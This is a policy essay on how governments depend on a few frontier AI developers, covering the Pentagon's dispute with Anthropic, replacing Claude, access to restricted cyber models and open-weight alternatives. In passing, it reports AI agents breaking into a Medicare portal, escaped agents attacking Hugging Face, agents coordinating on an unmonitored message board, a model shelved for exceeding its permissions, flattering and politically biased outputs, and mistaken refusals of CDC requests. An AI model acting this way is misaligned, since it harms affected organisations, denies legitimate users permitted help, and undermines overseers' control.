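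An "any lawful use" clause would not have solved Hugging Face's problem, because a model's training and filters can still make it refuse requests that the clause allows. When Claude refused the CDC's requests, the agency needed Anthropic's help to get the model working. An agency that plans to use a model in emergencies should test it beforehand on the requests it expects to make, and get the supplier to promise to fix mistaken refusals quickly.

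The ruling also gives agencies a way to remove a supplier without proving bad intent. If a model repeatedly exceeded its instructions, an agency could exclude it under section 4713 even if the developer had tried hard to prevent this. That could be useful after an incident, when it may take months to learn whether a fault was deliberate, accidental or the result of careless training.

This power has no obvious limit. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every frontier model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its permissions, which is at least as worrying as refusing some questions about disease. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the department could exclude almost any developer, so it could single out one with which it was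 in a dispute.

### Exclusion is not control

Excluding Anthropic means the department stops buying from it. Anthropic keeps the weights, the training records and the staff who understand the model, and it can still sell Claude to everyone else. The department loses access to new versions and to Anthropic's engineers, and has to replace Claude wherever its staff relied on it.

Excluding a company also does not protect the government from that company's models. After Trump's order in February, State Department officials told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". An Anthropic model later filed visa applications on the department's website. Lin had suspended the order by then, but it would not have prevented the filings, because the model was being tested and reached the site without a government contract.

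The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, its most capable model at the time, and briefed officials on it. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic, and news outlets reported that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, had begun using the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was a likely saboteur.

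### Who should decide what a model is used for?

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

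The objection is partly practical. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two exclusions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations. Still, a commander under attack may not have time for a phone call. An officer using models from several companies would also have to remember what each company forbids.

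The department says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two exclusions would have had little practical effect on it. But it could reasonably object to them in principle, since another supplier might want to exclude something the military does need.

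Anthropic's best argument is that developers know their models' faults better than customers do. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave". Armies normally want manufacturers to tell them when a weapon is unreliable, even though they may choose to use it anyway. A manufacturer that expects to be punished for reporting faults may not report them.

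Anthropic also did not try to keep the department dependent on it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A supplier's refusal has little force when the buyer can easily switch, but switching was hard for the department. Michael later said that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI and that this would never happen again, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic's refusal would have mattered much less if the department had already been running a second model on its classified systems. The department's position was weak at least as much because it depended on one supplier as because that supplier was private.

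Both sides could have had most of what they wanted without a designation. The department could have let its agreement with Anthropic end, bought unrestricted models from another company and told its main contractors to do the same. Anthropic could have kept its exclusions, though it would have lost the business. The department argued in court that ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. But Michael did not mention this problem in his memo, and Lin pointed to existing rules that appear to cover it.

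### What other developers accepted

At their February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the department broke with Anthropic.

OpenAI said that its agreement allowed all lawful purposes, although it named mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons among its red lines. The limits in the wording it first published mostly referred to existing law and department policy. After criticism, the company announced additional language against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that it would run its models in the cloud, control its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. xAI and Google reportedly also accepted "lawful use" terms for classified work. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot compare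 them clause by clause.

| | Anthropic before the dispute | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those allowed by a usage policy written for the department | All lawful purposes |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Ruled out by the usage policy | Ruled out, with reference to existing law |
| Autonomous weapons | Ruled out by the usage policy | Limited where law or department policy requires human control |
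| Developer's technical control after delivery | None | Control of its safety filters |

In an internal memo leaked to the press, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right that a ban tied to existing law does not address his worry about surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, though, it has more practical influence over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI accepted broader uses but kept control of filters that can stop a model from answering, whereas Anthropic had stricter terms and no way to enforce them. In an incident, OpenAI's staff might notice a fault sooner and be able to tighten the filters, but the department would depend on them to do it. The arrangement is odd because the department's original complaint about Anthropic was that a supplier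 might interfere with a model during an operation.

### Will companies still report problems?

The dispute could make developers less willing to tell the government about faults in their models. This is an inference from the CDC case, in which Anthropic learned of a problem, helped fix it and kept the customer, but the government later cited the problem in court as a reason not to trust the company. No published evidence shows that a company has withheld an incident report because of what happened to Anthropic.

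The evidence that companies are afraid is about public criticism and contracts, not incidents. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports Anthropic's argument that the case affects every contractor whose views the government dislikes. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open discussion of the technology's dangers. These groups were supporting Anthropic in a lawsuit, so they had reason to stress the harm, but a contractor with a large federal business would be foolish to ignore how the government treated Anthropic.

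Anthropic kept disclosing its models' incidents after the dispute. It may have felt safer doing so because Lin's injunction had already blocked the broadest bans. It also sells to many private customers who value candour, and it would have looked worse if someone else had revealed the incidents. A smaller company that relied on military contracts might decide not to disclose.

Insisting on safeguards may also be riskier than before. Mondaq notes that, under the D.C. Circuit's reading, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can all count as "manipulation" if they threaten to disrupt the government's use of a product. A developer that drops a restriction from its contract but trains its model to refuse the same request could therefore still face exclusion. For a supplier worried about exclusion, the safest course might be to remove the safeguard or keep it quietly.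 In either case, the agency would know less about how the model is likely to behave.

Michael, who wrote the memo calling Anthropic hostile, is also designing the government's process for reporting incidents. Even if he designs it well, a developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing fault will remember how he treated the last company that told his department what its model could not safely do.

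The reporting rules could reduce this fear without forcing an agency to keep a dangerous model. An agency should be able to respond to a report by suspending the model or ending its own contract. The rules could bar it from using the report to cut the company off from other agencies or private customers, unless it had independent evidence of sabotage. Companies would still lose some business by being candid, but they would know roughly how much in advance.

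## How far do agencies depend on the same few companies to respond?

The Department of War needed about seven months to stop using Claude. It could have switched off its copies at any time, but its staff would have had nothing to use instead.

An agency that depends on a model for its work can't suspend the model without stopping that work. Agencies also depend on frontier developers for defence. The models best at finding flaws in government software would be just as useful to an attacker, so agencies want to use them first. Developers largely decide who gets access.

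### Replacing Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the department's security requirements for classified systems. For more than a year afterwards, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those systems, according to Scientific American. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former department official, told the magazine that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of other software and could not set off a weapon.

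The most important of these programs was Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Analysts used Claude with Maven to pick out possible targets and to help write one-page briefs for their superiors. Developers had also used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to build some of Maven's prompts and automated workflows, so Palantir could not simply replace Claude with another model.

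Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its work to another provider. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military used Claude in the war. The order to remove Anthropic's technology covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative".

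In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June, the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, including all the work on Maven, which had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

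On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks after his deadline.

MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to several people familiar with the matter, the department had been using Claude until the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim about Maven, since several of the BBC's sources said that analysts used Claude through Maven. Offices may have kept separate access after the main platform moved. Michael had a reason to make the change sound quick, but many of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and some were contractors with interests of their own.

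The department may have kept using Claude even after the October announcement. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November an interviewer asked Michael whether the department used Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and also ruled out supply chain work and anything else Anthropic had refused to do, but he did not rule out other uses.

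### What the change cost

Nobody seems to have published the total cost of replacing the models. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, called it "substantial" in a Reuters report carried by Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). He estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department says it moved faster than that.

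Losing Claude disrupted work. By March, staff were doing some searches of large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, and developers complained that they would lose agents they had built to sift data. Contractors had to change suppliers too. The investment firm J2 Ventures said ten of its start-ups were replacing Claude in their defence work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

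Opinions differ on whether the replacements are as good as Claude. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, a US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the department's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let staff build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

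Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's models had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He was speaking as a supplier to the military (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Even if he is right, the change went smoothly partly because the department could keep using Claude until its replacements were ready, which it could not have done if Claude had developed a dangerous fault.

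A real emergency would probably have sped up the work, though. Some staff deliberately delayed it because they were still building things with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. A fault that endangered soldiers would have ended most of these delays. Officials could also have shortened certification, but even if they had cut seven months to one, the department would have gone a month without a tool it was using to fight a war.

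### Eight agreements, fewer developers

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists preventing "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier, as one of the aims. Some companies had not yet finalised their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the department did not say what it was paying.

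| Company | What it mainly brings | What was known by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and the models behind it | In use, according to Sankar |
| Google | Gemini | In use, according to Sankar |
| SpaceX | Grok, from xAI | In use, according to Sankar |
| Nvidia | Nemotron, an open-weight model | In use, according to Sankar |
| Reflection | Models from a newer start-up that Nvidia backs | Had not publicly released a model by early July |
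| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Cloud infrastructure | Approved for the same networks |

Only four of the eight companies develop models that Sankar says the military is using. Three of the others are there mainly to run other companies' models, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the department had chosen the fourth, Reflection, when it had no public model. The four developers include two of the three companies that lead frontier development, OpenAI and Google, but not the third, Anthropic.

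Still, relying on four companies is much better than relying on one. Staff on unclassified systems also have a choice. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August.

A new supplier may also refuse some tasks. OpenAI says its contracts with the Defense Department forbid "high-stakes automated decisions", in addition to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An agency that plans to fall back on OpenAI would need to check whether that ban covers its most urgent work. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the contracts. Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) asked whether the terms were identical and how the department tested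 different companies' models against each other for a given job.

The department also still depends on Palantir. Users can now choose between models inside Maven, but that choice won't help them if Maven itself fails.

### Who gets the strongest cyber models?

An agency can usually find another model to summarise documents, but it has fewer options when it needs the best available model to find flaws in its own software.

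In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was concerned that criminals could use the model to find serious software flaws, just as defenders could. Anthropic itself chose who received access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The recipients included about a dozen large companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and some 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

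The NSA was reportedly using Mythos by 1 May, despite Trump's ban. One source told the BBC that department employees used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". Michael said in May that Mythos's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities made it "a separate national security moment", which officials were handling across the government.

This is probably the best evidence of how much agencies need these models. If the October announcement also covers the NSA, the agency has given up a tool it considered worth an exception a few months earlier.

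In June the US government took over some of the decisions about who could use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's ban on foreign access reportedly made no exception for officials of allied governments. When the department began to ease the ban, it started with selected American organisations. Until the ban ended, an allied agency needed the consent of both Anthropic and the US government to use the model.

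OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra widely, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. In a July statement, the company listed cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. That statement predates Astra's September release, so it does not show whether any of these partners has the restricted functions.

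UK AISI has used its access to restricted models to judge how dangerous they were. That access doesn't mean British agencies could use the same models to repair their own systems.

Governments without access have a fair complaint. They have to defend their systems against whatever attackers can obtain, but a private company in another country may decide whether they can use the best tools to do it.

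The developers also have good reasons to limit access. Every additional recipient is another place from which an attacker could steal access, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily check what a foreign security agency does with a model that is as good at breaking into systems as at patching them. Governments outside the programme still benefit if Microsoft and Apple use Mythos to fix their products, because every ministry that installs the updates is safer.

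Microsoft won't repair software that an agency wrote or configured itself. OpenAI's agent got into a portal that Services Australia ran, and an update to a commercial product might not have fixed the weakness. An agency with many such systems needs either access to a strong cyber model or a company that has access to one and will check the systems for it.

An agency also needs access to these models fairly soon. If other developers catch up on cyber skills as quickly as Moonshot does on Epoch AI's general index, which is uncertain, restricting a model gives defenders only four or five months before similar skills are available elsewhere. An agency that spends four months negotiating access would then have little time left to patch.

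Access to models also matters during an incident. Model refusals hindered Hugging Face's investigators in July, so an agency should arrange in advance for a developer to relax the filters on the agency's account.

### One fault, many users

If many agencies use the same model, one failure can affect them all at once. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT and the API, were down or badly disrupted for more than four hours. OpenAI traced the outage to a new monitoring service that overloaded the systems managing its servers. The overload also locked out the engineers trying to remove the service.

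A second developer's model would have helped in that outage, but it might not help when the outage is at a company both developers rely on. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Cloudflare restored most traffic after about three hours and fixed the remaining problems within six hours.

Government decisions can cause much longer outages than technical failures. The Commerce Department's order in June took Fable 5 offline for 18 days, about a hundred times as long as OpenAI's outage in 2024. An agency that prepares only for technical failures would be ready for an interruption of only a few hours.

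Failures are harder to notice when a model keeps running but makes mistakes. The pseudonymous writer prue (2025) worries in *AI in Government* that models from different developers could make the same mistakes, because they have similar designs and learn from overlapping data. Most also run on Nvidia chips, so a flaw in those could affect several developers at once. However, the essay's two main examples each involved only one company's product. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, and xAI's Grok began inserting political claims into unrelated answers. Switching to another company's product would have avoided either fault.

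Better evidence for the worry comes from a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even when different companies had built them. The study used test questions and a résumé-screening task rather than government work, and the models are now old, so the exact figure may not carry over.

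Shared errors matter if an agency uses one model to check another. Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example runs its 40,000 daily claims through two models, each of which puts 2 percent in the wrong group. Staff check only the claims on which the models disagree, so they miss any claim that both models get wrong. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, staff will miss 16 claims a day. If the models share half their mistakes, staff will miss 400.

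### Preparing to do without a model

Three preparations can make it easier for an agency to suspend a model. They protect against different problems.

| Problem | Second supplier | Manual work | Agency's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's service goes down | Helps, unless both suppliers rely on the same cloud or network company | Helps, but slowly | Helps |
| The developer withdraws, or the government bans it | Helps | Helps, but slowly | Keeps working if the agency may still use it, but without updates |
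| The model has a dangerous fault | Helps, unless the other model shares the fault | Helps, but slowly | Has the same fault, though an earlier version may not |
| The platform around the model fails | Does not help | Helps, if staff can still reach the data | Does not help |

The Department of War has required second suppliers before. According to prue, from the 1960s to the 1980s it wanted at least two plants to be able to make any critical electronic component. Both plants could make a chip to the same design, so an engineer could swap one plant's chip for the other's. AI models are harder to swap. The department had to rebuild parts of Maven to replace Claude, and instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

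An agency therefore has to keep its second model in regular use. The benefits agency could send a tenth of its claims, 4,000 a day, to another developer's model. It would pay for two integrations and two sets of security tests, and staff would have to maintain both. But the agency would learn how the backup performs on real claims before having to rely on it.

The backup also needs spare capacity, which is harder to find when there are so few developers. Suppose three companies serve 40, 30 and 30 percent of all users, and a government suspends the largest company's model. If its customers divide evenly between the other two, each must handle two-thirds more work overnight. They might ration access, and an agency without a priority clause in its contract could end up behind private customers. A backup supplier should therefore promise a specific amount of capacity, and will charge for keeping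 it free.

Manual work doesn't depend on any developer, but it is slow. If an experienced clerk can sort 200 claims a day, the benefits agency would need 200 clerks to replace its model, and no agency will pay that many people just to cover outages. It could keep 20 who practise regularly and have them sort the most urgent tenth of the claims while the rest wait. Managers should decide in advance which claims count as urgent and run drills to check that the clerks can still do the job.

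Some military work leaves even less room for this. Sankar says that planning a thousand strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. He sells the software, so the real saving may be much smaller. But even if he exaggerates tenfold, planners could not keep up the same pace by hand. A commander who suspected a fault in the model would have to either suspend it and strike fewer targets or keep using it despite the risk.

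Running its own copy of a model protects an agency most in a dispute with the supplier. Anthropic could not switch off the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so military work continued without interruption when their relationship collapsed the day before a war began. Fable 5's customers used a hosted model and lost access within hours of the Commerce Department's letter. The Pentagon seems to want the same protection with its new suppliers. Stanley said engineers were working to install the alternatives to Claude in government-controlled environments, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*.

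Such a copy requires secure hardware, staff with clearances and a developer willing to install it. It also becomes outdated. After a year, it may still be adequate for summarising reports, so an agency can keep one in reserve for that work. But a copy used to find software flaws could fall behind the models available to attackers within months, and the agency would again have to ask a developer for a newer model.

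## Would more companies, open models or public ownership make response easier?

An agency that needs a newer model would have more choice with thirty frontier developers than with three. It might also prefer a model that anyone can download, or one from a government-owned developer. The table compares these options by how easily a government could learn of an incident, get evidence, contain the harm and find a temporary replacement model.

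| Arrangement | Notice | Evidence | Containment | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few private hosts, as today | Depends on the company, but officials know whom to call | Extensive, but in the company's hands | Fast, if the company agrees or the law compels it | Hard to find |
| Many private hosts | Harder, with more companies to watch | No easier | As fast for one model, slower for a fault that many share | Easier |
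| Open-weight models | Good for an agency's own copy, poor for other copies | Anyone can examine the model, but only the operator has logs | Immediate for an agency's own copy, impossible for all copies | Easier, but some months behind the best |
| Government-held copies of private models | Good for the government's own use, no better elsewhere | The agency has its own logs and a model to test; the developer has the rest | Immediate, but only for the government's copy | Good until the copy is out of date |
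| Public ownership | Easier for ministers, perhaps harder for the public | Available by order | Available by order | No easier, perhaps harder |

### Thirty developers instead of three

More companies would have made little difference to notice or evidence in the main cases of 2026. Even with 30 developers, OpenAI would still have taken 55 days to discover that its agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal, and the other 29 would have had no logs of it to offer. Hugging Face might have taken longer to trace its attackers, because it didn't know whose agents they were and would have had more companies to ask.

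More companies would make it easier to find a substitute. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could have switched to many suppliers instead of two or three. But an agency can have too few suppliers even when the market has several. The Department of War relied on Claude alone for classified work although OpenAI and Google also had leading models, so it needed more approved suppliers rather than more developers.

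More developers would also mean more places where something can go wrong. If each has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident is 27 percent with three developers and 96 percent with thirty. If they all have equal market shares and each incident takes one developer's model offline, users lose the same amount of service on average in both cases, because with thirty developers there are ten times as many incidents, each a tenth as large. Small outages are easier to cope with, so for customers this favours having more companies.

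Having more companies does not help the victims of an escaped agent, though, because a developer with a thirtieth of the market could have run the agents that attacked Hugging Face if its models had been good enough at hacking.

With more developers, each would also get less oversight. If CAISI divided its $10 million a year equally among three developers, it could spend about $3.3 million on each. With thirty, it could spend about $333,000 on each, which is less than the value of the model use that OpenAI gave METR for a single investigation. Competition may also tempt companies to cut corners on safety to release models sooner, a danger CNAS acknowledges.

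Officials might be able to work through the cloud companies instead, since thirty developers would probably still rent computers from a handful of them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud companies could become "quasi-regulators", citing Amazon's part in the Fable 5 case. A cloud company can turn off the computers, but it may know little about why a customer's model misbehaved.

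### What is easier with only a few companies

The US government can gather most of the leading American developers in one room, as it did for the White House Accord in September. In an emergency, officials could telephone all of them within an hour, but the calls would help only if the people who answered knew about the incident. On 7 July, for example, OpenAI's incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board that the company's agents had been using.

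A small number of companies can also agree on common procedures quickly. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a playbook for responding to them (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). With such a scale, Amazon and Anthropic might have disagreed less in June. Competitors that coordinate this closely risk breaking antitrust law, so CNAS wants the government to clarify what they may share for safety purposes.

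Finally, one suspension can cover a very large number of users. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and a single letter from the Commerce Department led it to cut them all off. Anthropic could do this because it hosted the model, but the letter affected so many users because the company was so large. If thirty developers' models had shared a flaw, Commerce would have had to write to all thirty and check that each had complied.

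A large host can also preserve evidence about all its customers at once. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and said this policy hurt its dealings with customers. A smaller developer in greater need of business might not have imposed it. Even 30 days would be too short for an incident that took as long to discover as the Medicare breach.

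### Is competition policy the remedy?

People who favour competition policy argue that a government cannot bargain properly with a company it cannot do without. CNAS recommends that officials define acceptable levels of concentration in each part of the AI industry. David Sacks also worries about concentration, but fears that the government will make it worse. In July he called the leading closed developers "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

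The usual reply is that competition cases take too long. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, when he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The case took almost five years, whereas a leading AI model stays in front for about three months. By the time a court broke up today's leading companies, others could have overtaken them. A court also can't expect to get two frontier developers by dividing one company's research team and computers.

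Monopoly cases are too slow to rely on during an incident, but governments can also use antitrust law to prepare years ahead. Merger review is much quicker. US law generally makes companies wait 30 days before completing a large merger, and regulators could use that time to stop a leading developer from buying one of the few companies able to replace it. They could also look harder at deals like Amazon's investment in Anthropic, which left Amazon as investor, supplier, competitor and accuser in the same dispute.

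An agency that wants a second supplier can get one sooner by signing a contract than through competition policy. Competition policy can keep that supplier independent, but it can't give investigators access to any company's logs.

### What an agency can do with open weights

In July, hosted models' safety filters could not distinguish Hugging Face's investigators from attackers, so the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model they can run on their own servers vetted and ready before an incident.

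An agency could run its own copy of an open-weight model, so it would have its own logs and could stop the copy at any moment. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that providers can't change or retire an open-weight model that somebody already uses, so an investigator can keep the exact version for as long as a case lasts. Researchers can also study the weights directly.

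But nobody can take an open model away from criminals either. A government could ask the large cloud companies to stop offering it, but private copies would keep running. If a criminal uses one of those copies for an attack, the only logs are on the criminal's computer.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, the successor to Hugging Face's model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The host of a closed model might notice a customer doing this and close the account.

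Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a model during an attack and most hospitals don't. A government that wants hospitals to benefit would probably have to run the model for them.

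### How far behind are open models?

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what the testers measure. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. That gap is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in hacking skills may be longer. On 16 October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in this area. UK AISI had earlier put GLM-5.2, released in June, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of a closed model from February, four months earlier, but that its overall abilities were closer to those of one from December 2025. The three organisations use different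 tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap grew or shrank over the summer. UK AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in closed models' hacking skills.

A model half a year behind the frontier is probably good enough for reading logs during a response, as it was for Hugging Face. It is less suited to finding flaws before an attacker with a stronger model does. An agency with access to the restricted cyber models should use them to find flaws and keep an open model for emergencies.

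The lag also limits how long suspension remains useful. If the recent pattern holds, a dangerous skill that first appears in a hosted model will appear in an open model about half a year later, and nobody can withdraw the open model.

The best open-weight models are also mostly Chinese. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that an American model attacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese model. An agency that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers keeps its data away from Z.ai, but it still depends on Chinese companies for newer versions. Its own government may also block access. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department considered trade restrictions in 2025 that would have effectively cut off American companies from several Chinese developers unless they had a licence.

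### Copies in government hands

A government could instead hold copies of closed models, as the Department of War did with Claude. The department could not have learned about an incident elsewhere from those copies, and switching them off would not have affected anyone else's access to Claude.

Congress could extend this idea by requiring developers to deposit a copy of each model with a body such as CAISI, which would open it only after an incident. In July, a deposited copy would have let investigators test the research model that OpenAI had locked away, provided the law covered unreleased models. They would also have needed a copy of the environment the model ran in, because the behaviour depended on about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. OpenAI would still have held the logs of the attack.

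Every deposit of weights gives spies another place to steal them from, so the government would need extremely good security. It would also need help to run the models. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers even inside the NSA, which employs many people with technical skills.

The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, calls the government's access to an existing model a "depreciating asset" because the model would fall behind the frontier within a quarter. The model would then be less useful as a substitute for frontier models, but investigators could still use it as evidence, since they need the version that was running at the time of the incident.

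### Owning part of a developer

The US government has recently shown some interest in owning shares in AI companies. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that officials were considering a stake, and Trump later told *TIME* "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent. The Pentagon's Emil Michael opposes government ownership and said "I hope not" when asked about it in September, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

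Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government equity stakes overlook their civic benefits. But a small stake would do little to help the government respond to incidents. In 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of Intel and did not get a board seat. Ordinary shareholders have no general right to read a company's operating logs. Even a government-appointed director would owe duties to the company and could not freely pass what they learned to an investigator.

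Owning shares would also give the government a reason not to act. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion. If suspending a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on paper.

A "golden share", which carries special powers, would be more useful. The U.S. government has one in U.S. Steel. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares that would let governments veto an AI company's decisions when public safety is at risk. A government could use this veto to stop a developer from restarting a suspended model. A veto alone wouldn't produce evidence, so the agreement would also have to cover notice and access to logs.

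### Owning all of one

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman wants the government to go much further, because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Under full ownership, ministers could order a lab to report an incident, hand over its logs or stop a model, without arguing about contracts or emergency powers.

The president could not simply take over an AI company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War without Congress. Congress could pass a law to buy or take a developer, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners just compensation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. With OpenAI valued at $1.4 trillion, buying both would cost almost $2.4 trillion. Google's AI laboratory is part of a much larger company, so Congress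 would have to decide which parts to take. The Cairo Review says a takeover would also raise questions about liability, intellectual property and antitrust.

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government can use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission if it pays for them. The law does not require a company to hand over secret files, so the government would still not have the weights it needs to run the model.

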